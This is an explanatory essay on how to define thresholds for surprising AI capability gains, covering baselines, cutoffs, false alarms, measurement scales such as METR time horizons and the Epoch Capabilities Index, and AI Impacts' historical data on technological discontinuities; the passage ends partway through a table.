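# Thresholds for surprising AI capability gains and the choice of baseline

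## What a threshold for surprising capability gains is made of

A threshold for surprising capability gains is a rule for deciding when artificial intelligence has improved by more than expected. Forecasters use such rules to decide when to revise their predictions, evaluators use them to warn governments, and at least one AI company has put one into its safety policy. Most talk of surprise relies on intuition, which is a poor substitute for a rule. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) remark in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people quickly come to treat startling new abilities as normal, which makes it hard to judge accurately how fast capability is growing.

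A rule for identifying surprising capability gains has to specify which trend new results are compared with. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had "substantially exceeded" the institute's trends. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of task AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The new models beat both trends, so AISI didn't have to choose between them. Slightly weaker models might have beaten the 8-month trend but only matched the 4.7-month one, and then whether their results counted as surprising would have depended on which trend was the baseline.

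### The parts of a rule

Any rule starts from a progress measure, a number that represents AI capability. AISI uses the length of cybersecurity task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 16 minutes. No such measure is generally accepted. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky doubted that anyone could define the vertical axis of a capability chart without fierce debate among experts. He had often heard one AI researcher call a new result huge while another called it minor.

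The measure can decide whether there is a surprise at all. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a similar task length for software work, and AISI fitted a trend to those results too. Without Mythos Preview the software doubling time was 4.2 months; with it, 4.0. The model that broke the cyber trend hardly moved the software one. (The comparison is loose, because one extra point seldom shifts a fitted line by much, but it is a reason not to read "AI is ahead of trend" into a result on one kind of task.)

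The reference period is the stretch of past time used to set the expected pace. The 4.7-month estimate covers the time since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Doubling every 8 months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. A sixfold gain over twelve months would therefore be ordinary under the faster estimate but more than twice the expected gain under the slower one.

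The baseline is the progress to expect if the pace of the reference period continues. The analyst finds it by extrapolation, which in its simplest form means drawing a straight trend line as close as possible to the past results and extending it to the present. The line's slope is the amount the measure rises per year. A result's residual is its vertical distance from the line, positive if the result is above the line and negative if it is below.

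Task lengths grow exponentially, so analysts usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. One minute is as far from two minutes as one hour is from two hours. On this scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per year, about 2.6 for the faster estimate above and 1.5 for the slower. A residual represents the ratio of a model's actual task length to its expected one. A model with twice the expected task length is one doubling above the line, which is 4.7 months of progress by the faster estimate and 8 months by the slower.

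Accelerating growth can look steady on a logarithmic chart. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plotted the revenue of frontier AI companies on one, and the line looks pretty straight. But revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

The line does not have to be straight, either. AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for sudden advances, acknowledges in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried to rely less on judgment. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, it fitted several candidate curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it.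 For three of the four measures, a pair of separate straight lines did best, so a single line would have been the wrong baseline for recent years.

The next component is the cutoff, the distance above the baseline at which a result counts as surprising. AI Impacts measures that distance in years of earlier progress. By this measure, chess programs made a leap of a little over five years in 2007. Nuclear weapons made a leap of about 6,000 years in the effectiveness of explosives, according to an AI Impacts statement printed in Discover. The group describes advances of more than about ten years in one step as rare, so the chess result would fall short of that mark even though it is plainly visible as a break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) counts ten events worth more than a century of earlier progress and 53 that were smaller or less robust.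 How often technology is said to leap ahead therefore depends partly on the chosen cutoff.

The last part of a threshold is confirmation, the further evidence required before an alarm counts. In the cyber case, it seems safe to conclude that the two models were really better. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks, one of which no model had finished before. How much better they were is much less clear. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite was too easy to show the limit of its ability. AISI declined to say whether the results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

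The institute checked whether its earlier estimate of 4.7 months depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This supports the baseline but can't confirm the alarm, which was based on two models.

Waiting for confirmation can mean recognizing a real speedup late. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's figures, METR's original report gave a doubling time of 7 months and noted, based on only six data points, that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every 3 to 5 months. METR's later update, with more long tasks in the test, put recent growth well above the old estimate. This supported the earlier suggestion of a speedup, but six points had been too few to establish it at the time.

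### Jumps, accelerations and unlikely results

People call a capability gain surprising when it is a jump, an acceleration, or a result that forecasters had thought improbable. A jump is a one-off rise above the expected level, after which progress continues at its old pace. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the pace of progress. An improbable result need not involve any change in the trend.

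An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose an index of AI capability takes the values 101, 108, 120, 132 and 139 in years 0 to 4. The best-fitting line starts at 100 and rises 10 points a year. The residuals are +1, −2, 0, +2 and −1. Their standard deviation, the typical size of the scatter around the line, is about 1.8 points after correcting for the fact that the line was fitted to the same five readings.

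The trend line reaches 150 in year 5, but a reading somewhat above or below that would be no surprise. A prediction interval gives the range in which the new reading should fall with a stated probability, here 95%, if the old trend continues. If the scatter around the line is normally distributed, the interval for year 5 runs from 141.6 to 158.4. This is much wider than two standard deviations either side, because five readings give only a rough estimate of the slope, and the effect of an error in the slope grows with every year of extrapolation. The table shows the upper end of the interval next to three possible futures.

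| Year | Baseline | Upper end of 95% interval | Jump | Acceleration | Trend unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 158.4 | 162 | 154 | 150 |
| 6 | 160 | 169.7 | 172 | 168 | 160 |
| 7 | 170 | 181.2 | 182 | 182 | 170 |

In the jump column, the index gains an extra 12 points in year 5, worth 1.2 years of earlier progress, and then goes back to 10 points a year. In the acceleration column, it gains 14 points every year. Both reach 182 in year 7, which is 12 points above the baseline, and a reader who saw only that figure could not tell which had happened. The difference would be easy to see by year 12, when the index is at 232 after the jump and 252 under the acceleration.

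The final column has neither, but it could still astonish people. Suppose forecasters believed the easy gains were over and gave a 3% chance to any reading above 145 in year 5. If the index then reached 150, exactly on its trend line, the forecasters would be badly wrong. The reverse is also possible. If everyone knew that a company was about to release a model trained with far more computing power, they might have given a reading of 160 or more a 60% chance. The jump to 162 would then break the trend without surprising anyone.

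Real cases fit this distinction fairly well. Chess in 2007 was a jump, at least on AI Impacts' reading of the chart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, is an example of an acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

The clearest example of an improbable result is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project had given such a fast pace less than a 4% chance three months earlier. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the estimate unsurprising and was surprised only that others were surprised.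 Two people can agree on how far a result is from a trend line, but a low probability is always a particular forecaster's judgment, so anyone writing a rule based on probabilities has to specify whose forecasts to use.

### Two ways to be wrong, and who pays for them

A false alarm occurs when the rule flags a result that is due only to chance. A missed gain is a real jump or acceleration that the rule fails to flag. For a given set of data, moving the cutoff to reduce false alarms increases missed gains, and vice versa.

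The invented series shows the tradeoff between false alarms and late detection. With the cutoff at the upper end of the 95% interval, an unchanged trend has a 2.5% chance of setting off a false alarm in year 5. This rule detects the jump at once, but it misses the acceleration in years 5 and 6 and detects it only in year 7, by less than a point. With the cutoff at two standard deviations above the line, about 3.7 points, the rule detects the acceleration in year 5, at a reading of 154. But an unchanged trend would also exceed that cutoff about 13% of the time, because the cutoff doesn't account for how imprecisely five readings determine the line.

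Whether a missed gain or a false alarm is worse depends on who is using the threshold. Forecasters can tolerate a few false alarms because they can correct an overreaction in their next update. The AI Futures Project, for example, plans to revise its predictions regularly as evidence comes in (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Both errors are more serious for a public evaluator. AISI tracks the pace of cyber capability to help governments prepare, and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. A missed gain leaves those businesses prepared only for less capable attackers, while repeated false alarms would teach them to ignore later warnings.

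AI companies watch above all for acceleration, because a company that waits for firm confirmation of it might have very little time left to act. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* points out that some economic models predict that once AI agents automate AI research, many years of progress at the current rate could fit into months. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability gains. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a filing of 10 November 2026, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models rather than on observations of current ones. Outsiders may put the date earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that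 its mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

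## How capability is measured, and why the scale matters

Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of capability gains, so checking whether the company has met it requires a numerical measure of capability. Researchers mostly use percentage scores on benchmarks, the length of task a model can complete, or an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress across the same series of models can seem to slow down on one of these scales and speed up on another.

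### Percentage scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Scores can't rise above 100%, and the practical limit is often lower. MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from genetics to international law, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so no model can get much beyond 93% without cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives MMLU scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. A straight line through the first two scores would have reached 100% within about a year of GPT-4, so a forecaster who relied on it would have been disappointed by every later model.

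Scores can change very fast between the floor and the ceiling. Epoch AI lists models' scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition, beside their values on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose construction is described below.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% |
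| o1, medium setting | 140.8 | 73% |
| GPT-5, medium setting | 150.0 | 87% |

The gains from o1 and GPT-5 are nearly the same size on the index, but in percentages o1 looks impressive (up 66 points) and GPT-5 disappointing (up 14).

A common remedy is to convert percentages to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This stretches the scale near both ends, so that going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%. Even in log odds, GPT-5 still looks like a slowdown here, since the first step is 3.6 and the second is 0.9. A plausible explanation is that o1's training in step-by-step reasoning helped it more with competition mathematics than with most other tasks.

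*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff in how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. Questions of similar difficulty pick up small differences between models near that level but miss differences elsewhere. Questions of very different difficulty cover a wider range, but there are few at each level, so the scores are noisy. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of difficulties, which makes it possible to define gaps in its coverage exactly. Such gaps can make steady progress look like a surprising jump. If a test has many easy questions, many hard ones and few in between, a steadily improving model's score will stall in the middle and then rise sharply.

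### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about whether the way a test is scored can make capability gains surprising began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models got almost nothing right over a wide range of sizes and then improved steeply.

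Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the steepness came largely from the marking. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it scores about 11%. At 90% per digit it scores 35%, and at 98% it scores 82%. The underlying skill improves gradually while the score shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, much of the apparent suddenness went away. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks simply by marking them harshly. (Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual gains.)

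Later work partly supports both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit, so not all thresholds are artefacts. But in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve when plotted against general capability. They could predict these abilities from weaker models' results, so a forecaster who extrapolates along the right curve can anticipate a steep rise.

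Partial credit is not always the better measure. An attack on a computer network that needs twenty steps in a row fails if any step fails, so the defender cares about how often a model completes the whole attack. A model that manages each step 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time, and one that manages each step 97% of the time completes it 54% of the time.

### Task length in hours and in doublings

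METR avoids percentages by asking how long a task a model can handle. It paid programmers to do its tasks and timed them. The easiest take people a few seconds and the hardest, according to Lee, about 30 hours. METR then has each AI model attempt the tasks, records the successes and failures, and fits a curve to the chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

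Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half.

A hypothetical model with a 50% time horizon of one hour and *β* = 0.7 would succeed on 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed on about 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, so its 80% horizon, the kind AISI uses, is about a quarter of its 50% horizon. A one-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with an hour's work. It also doesn't mean that the model can run for an hour.

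The horizon estimates rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, came out two months before Opus 4.6 and had about half its horizon. The gain between those two models is about as large in hours as all the progress up to GPT-5.2, but on a logarithmic scale it is a single doubling. As long as growth stayed exponential, a straight-line baseline in hours would therefore flag almost every new record as surprising, while a straight line on a logarithmic scale would flag only records that came earlier than the trend predicts.

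It is hard to say how early Opus 4.6 came, because METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at one doubling every four months, and it includes GPT-5.2's estimate. METR's suite, like AISI's, has too few tasks hard enough to show the best models' limits, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

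METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks, so a cutoff measured in doublings is of little use above that level. Adding longer tasks is the obvious fix, but it would be expensive and hard to staff. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take the weeks off work.

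### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with ceilings by joining benchmarks together, so that a harder test takes over when an easier one fills up. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

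$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

This curve has the same form as METR's, but uses capability instead of the log of the horizon and difficulty instead of the log of the task length. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

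Only the scores are known at the start, and everything else has to be inferred from them. In an invented example, an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1, and the easy one's difficulty is fixed at 100.

- Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability is 100.
- Model B scores 82% on the easy test, which puts it 15 points above that test, at 115. It scores 18% on the hard test, so the hard test is 15 points above B, at 130.
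- Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%. This puts it 10 points above the test, at 140.

C is therefore 40 points ahead of A, although the two never took the same test. The comparison depends on B, so if B is unusually good at the easy test for a model of its general ability, 40 points overstates C's lead.

In the real index, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The version in Epoch AI's *Overview* uses 41 benchmarks.

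The formula contains only differences, so the zero is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes nothing. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between scores, such as the 15% between these two models, therefore have no useful meaning, and neither would a cutoff such as "10% above the baseline".

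These two anchor models have no margin of error because Epoch AI fixed their values. Every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them, and the intervals tend to widen with distance from them. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, with an interval of 148.6 to 150.8. Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in that data, scores 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is nearly three times as wide, and its width equals five or six months of progress at the recent pace. Any alarm would be about the newest models, whose positions on the scale are the least certain.

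A Bayesian fit, which estimates a range of plausible values instead of a single best one, may also produce more than one answer. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilt the index with groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. Four of its ten runs converged on a second solution, which moved the projected dates for AI overtaking some of these groups by a few months to years.

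Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. If a sudden leap produced a model that scored above 90% on nearly every test, that model would get no index value until harder tests were available.

The index also assumes that one number can represent capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did the reverse. The choice of benchmarks therefore favours some companies' models, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate values for fields such as mathematics to show how much. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The index also depends on how benchmarks are divided, since splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without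 adding information.

### Does capability have a natural vertical axis?

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's. Capability lined up well with the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), and they give the conversion

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which converts to a time horizon of a little under 4 minutes, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which converts to about 3 hours. Both time horizons are close to METR's own figures. The same models can therefore show steady progress on an index that gains the same number of points every year and explosive growth on a time horizon that multiplies every year.

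There is a serious argument that neither of them shows how fast capability is really growing, and that better data can't resolve Karnofsky's doubt about the vertical axis. To say that progress has sped up, one has to show that the gap between this year's models and last year's is larger than the gap the year before. Benchmarks are decent evidence of how models rank, since a model that wins on nearly every test is probably better, but they are much weaker evidence of the size of the gaps between models.

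The distances in the Epoch index depend on an assumption by Ho and colleagues that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped (logistic) curve, shifted and stretched. If every capability *C* is replaced by 2 to the power *C*, and the curves are adjusted to match, the predicted scores are exactly the same. Capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years then become 2, 4, 8 and 16, so steady progress becomes exponential, and no benchmark result could show which scale is right. The logistic curve is simple and customary, but it is hard to see why chess puzzles, science questions and programming jobs should all follow it.

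Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. A critic would answer that equal gains are equally impressive only by definition.

Capability is probably not proportional to the hours people need for a task, even though hours have a real zero and a familiar unit. If it were, the two months between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would have added as much capability as the whole earlier history of AI, and few people who used both models would say so. The time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case the exponential curve would partly reflect how much longer people take on harder tasks.

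The tests also change along with the models. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in or after April 2024, when their fitted trend gets steeper. Designers write tests that distinguish between the models available at the time, and many recent tests involve mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, at which reasoning models are especially strong. Some of the apparent acceleration could come from this shift. METR's results don't rule this out, because its suite also combines short, simple tasks with longer ones that need many steps.

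A threshold can work with any fixed scale that its users agree on beforehand, even if no scale is the true one. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line into a curve and alter the size of an abrupt change, but it can't create or remove a sudden jump or a sharp corner at a particular date. The scale behind the Epoch index also has some predictive success. The index predicted METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Users can often choose a scale that suits their decision. For example, AISI can warn about attacks on computer networks without knowing how capable a model is in general.

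This seems right, but it addresses the worry about curves better than the worry about changing tests. Models will approach the maximum score on any fixed set of tests within a few years, but once evaluators replace the tests, they can no longer be sure that the scale has stayed the same.

### Which models count

Even with an agreed scale, the trend depends on which models are included. Epoch AI fits its trends to frontier records, models that scored higher than everything released before them. Its September 2026 data has 23 of these among more than 200 models. Using all releases would give far more data, but the trend would track the average release instead of the frontier. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 156.5, and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, which OpenAI released twelve days later, scored 146.3. Many small, cheap models in one year would pull the average down even if the frontier advanced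 as usual. Coverage is also uneven because Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models, as it explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

A series of record scores has its own biases, since it can't fall and gains a data point only when a model beats the record. Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026 at 162.5, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) nor Claude Opus 5 (161.6) beat it in July. By 13 August Epoch AI's fitted trend had reached 164.5. The frontier was two points below the trend, within the normal scatter, but a rule based only on new records would have had no new data since June.

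Records also tend to be a little too high, because when many models have similar true ability and noisy scores, the top scorer probably had some luck. GPT-5 Pro counts as a record because it beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, with an interval about 3.6 points wide. Whether a score is a record also depends on which models it is compared with. Epoch AI keeps a separate series for models without reasoning training, in which GPT-4.5 is a record at 137.6, although o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier.

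Measured gains also depend on what counts as a single model, because many current models can think for longer before answering, at greater cost. Epoch AI scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 142.5 with a large allowance for thinking and 138.1 without it. A series that switched to the larger allowance would show a gain of more than four points without any new model.

The timing of releases also affects how large gains appear. If a company improves its models by one point a month, monthly releases show up as twelve small steps a year, while a single annual release shows up as a 12-point jump, which a cutoff of 10 points per release would flag. Periods with more releases also carry more weight in a fitted line. Public series date each model by its release, so a model its developer holds back for three months appears three months late, and one it never releases doesn't appear at all. If companies began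 to hold back their strongest models for longer, public data would show a slowdown while progress inside the companies continued. A company's index of its own models, such as Anthropic's, can avoid this delay, but outsiders can't easily check it.

The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards, and developers' reports, which may be selective. Epoch AI relies on its own tests and the leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting. It can do less about developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

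A model's index value can also change when its own scores haven't, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was at 138.0 in an earlier Epoch AI table and at 139.7 in the data of September 2026. That difference is more than a month of progress at the recent pace. Anyone who sets a threshold on the index therefore has to specify which edition of the data counts, and whether a later revision can cancel an alarm or raise one retrospectively.

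## How to express the size of a surprise

Evaluators who agree on an index and which edition of its data to use can still disagree about whether a model 6 points above the trend line is far above it. Index points mean little to outsiders and are not directly comparable with extra doublings of task length. Converting the excess into another unit solves this, but the same result can look large in one unit and small in another.

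Four units are useful. Let *e* be the excess over the baseline, *s* the baseline's slope per year, *σ* the standard deviation of past residuals, and *w* the length of the test window in years, which here is the time since the last record. If that last record was exactly on trend, then

$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{e}{s}, \qquad \text{rate ratio} = \frac{sw+e}{sw}$$

$$\text{standardised residual} = \frac{e}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P$$

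where *P* is the probability that the forecast gave to a result at least as high as the one that arrived.

The same invented example illustrates all four ways of expressing the size of a surprise. An index rises 15 points a year, about the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its past residuals have a standard deviation of 2 points. A new model scores 6 points above the trend line.

### Years ahead

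The model is 6/15 = 0.4 years ahead of the old trend, which would have reached the same level about five months later. Expressing the surprise as time is natural for anyone with a deadline. For example, a hospital that planned to replace its vulnerable software before AI models reached that level has about five months less than it thought. It also lets us compare fields as different as bridges and superconductors.

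AI Impacts measures from the last record instead of from a fitted line. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a trend that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development that reaches 800 makes 100 years of progress in 5, so it is 95 years ahead. The two methods agree when the last record was on trend. If the last record in the index example came six months ago and was 3 points below the line, the new model has gained 16.5 points. At the same slope, that is 1.1 years of progress in half a year, so AI Impacts' method would put the model 0.6 years ahead, compared with 0.4 when measured from the fitted line.

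Expressing a surprise as years ahead of the baseline partly avoids the dispute over which scale to use for capability. If an analyst changes the scale and converts the existing baseline to it, the baseline still reaches the new model's level on the same date. But if the analyst fits a new straight line on the new scale, that date can change. AlexNet, a neural network that entered the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, got 16.4% of images wrong, while every other entrant got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3 years ahead on the raw error rate, 4 on the logarithm of the error rate and 6 on its reciprocal. The contest had run only twice before, so there were too few earlier results to show which of these scales gave a straight line.

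Expressing a surprise in years of progress at the previous rate doesn't work when that rate was close to zero. AI Impacts gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at that rate. Similarly, if every model has scored about 0% on a benchmark, the first model to get anything right will look centuries ahead, whatever its score.

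### Rate ratio

Suppose the last on-trend record came out six months before the new model. At the old pace, the index would have risen 7.5 points in that time, but it rose 13.5, so the rate ratio is 1.8. If the last record came out only three months before, the expected gain was 3.75 points and the actual gain was 9.75, so the rate ratio is 2.6, even though the new model and the trend line are the same.

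The formula for the rate ratio simplifies to 1 plus the lead divided by the length of the window, both in years. A lead of 0.4 years therefore gives a ratio of 1.4 over a year and 5.8 over a month, so a rate ratio quoted without its window is close to meaningless. The ratio also depends on the scale. For example, it differs when task length is measured in hours rather than in doublings.

Even so, the rate ratio is the right unit for a threshold about acceleration, such as Anthropic's, provided the window is long enough. Over six months, a one-off jump of 6 points looks the same as a lasting rise in pace by a factor of 1.8, to 27 points a year. The two cases differ by two years after the last on-trend record. If the pace has risen, the index will be 24 points above the old line, which is 1.6 years ahead, and the ratio will still be 1.8. If the 6 points were a one-off jump, the index will still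 be 0.4 years ahead, but the ratio will have fallen to 1.2.

### Standard deviations and bits

The new model's standardised residual is 6/2 = 3, so it lies three standard deviations above the line. Unlike years ahead and the rate ratio, the standardised residual measures how unusual the result is given the scatter of past results. If past residuals had a standard deviation of 6 instead of 2, the new model would be only one standard deviation above the line, which would not be very surprising.

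A small advance can have a large standardised residual if earlier progress was smooth. Chess programs improved so smoothly that *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an account of AI Impacts' findings, calls a point only four years ahead of the trend eye-catching. When earlier progress was uneven, even a large advance may not stand out. AI Impacts counts eight jumps in the length of the longest bridge spans that each equalled more than ten years of progress, including four that equalled more than a century, but the record is so uneven that only the George Washington Bridge of 1931 struck Grace as clearly out of line.

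Three standard deviations become a probability only once the analyst assumes a distribution. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result at least that high is about 1 in 740, and the surprisal is 9.5 bits. One bit is the surprise of calling a fair coin correctly, so 9.5 bits is a little more than the surprise of nine heads in a row. (An analyst who would have been equally struck by a result 6 points below the line should double the probability, which takes off one bit.)

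If the analyst had to estimate the scatter from a few past results, the normal distribution understates the chance of a large surprise. With ten results, the usual choice is a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, one for each result minus two for the slope and height of the line. It has thicker tails, so the chance of a result at least three standard deviations above the line is about 1 in 117, six times the chance under the normal distribution. The surprisal is then about 7 bits, and allowing for error in the fitted line lowers it further.

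Surprisal can be calculated without a trend line. In the earlier example, the on-trend reading would have a surprisal of at least 5.1 bits for the forecasters who gave it at most a 3% chance, while the jump would have a surprisal of about 0.7 bits for those who gave it about a 60% chance. But a bad forecast can make the surprisal of an ordinary result arbitrarily large.

The table shows how an excess of 6 points looks against three different trends, with a six-month window and normally distributed scatter.

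| Trend | Years ahead | Rate ratio | Standardised residual | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year, scatter 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3 | 9.5 bits |
| 3 points a year, scatter 2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3 | 9.5 bits |
| 15 points a year, scatter 6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.7 bits |

A slower trend raises the years ahead and the rate ratio but doesn't change the other two measures, while a noisier trend changes only those other two. Requiring a result to pass cutoffs in both years and standard deviations would catch only results that are both large and unusual.

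### What AI Impacts found in the history of technology

AI Impacts combined two tests of roughly this kind in its study of past technologies. It collected about ninety suggestions of sudden advances from Facebook, Quora, a bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and turned some of them into 21 case studies covering 37 trends (38 in the study's summary statistics). It called a leap worth 10 to 100 years of progress moderate and a longer one large. A researcher also judged whether each leap was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. Even a large leap could fail this test if the data were sparse or noisy.

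The robustness test is in effect a standardised residual estimated by eye. AI Impacts found 88 leaps of more than ten years, of which 20 were robust. Of the 39 leaps of more than a century, 14 were robust. The other 25 came from trends so uneven or poorly recorded that a result a hundred years ahead was not clearly remarkable, which is a good reason not to rely on years alone.

One event can cause leaps in several trends, so the number of events is smaller. Of the 53 that fell short of a large robust leap, five produced robust leaps of between 10 and 100 years (the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa among them), and 48 produced leaps from trends too unclear to judge. These are the ten that did produce one:

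| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
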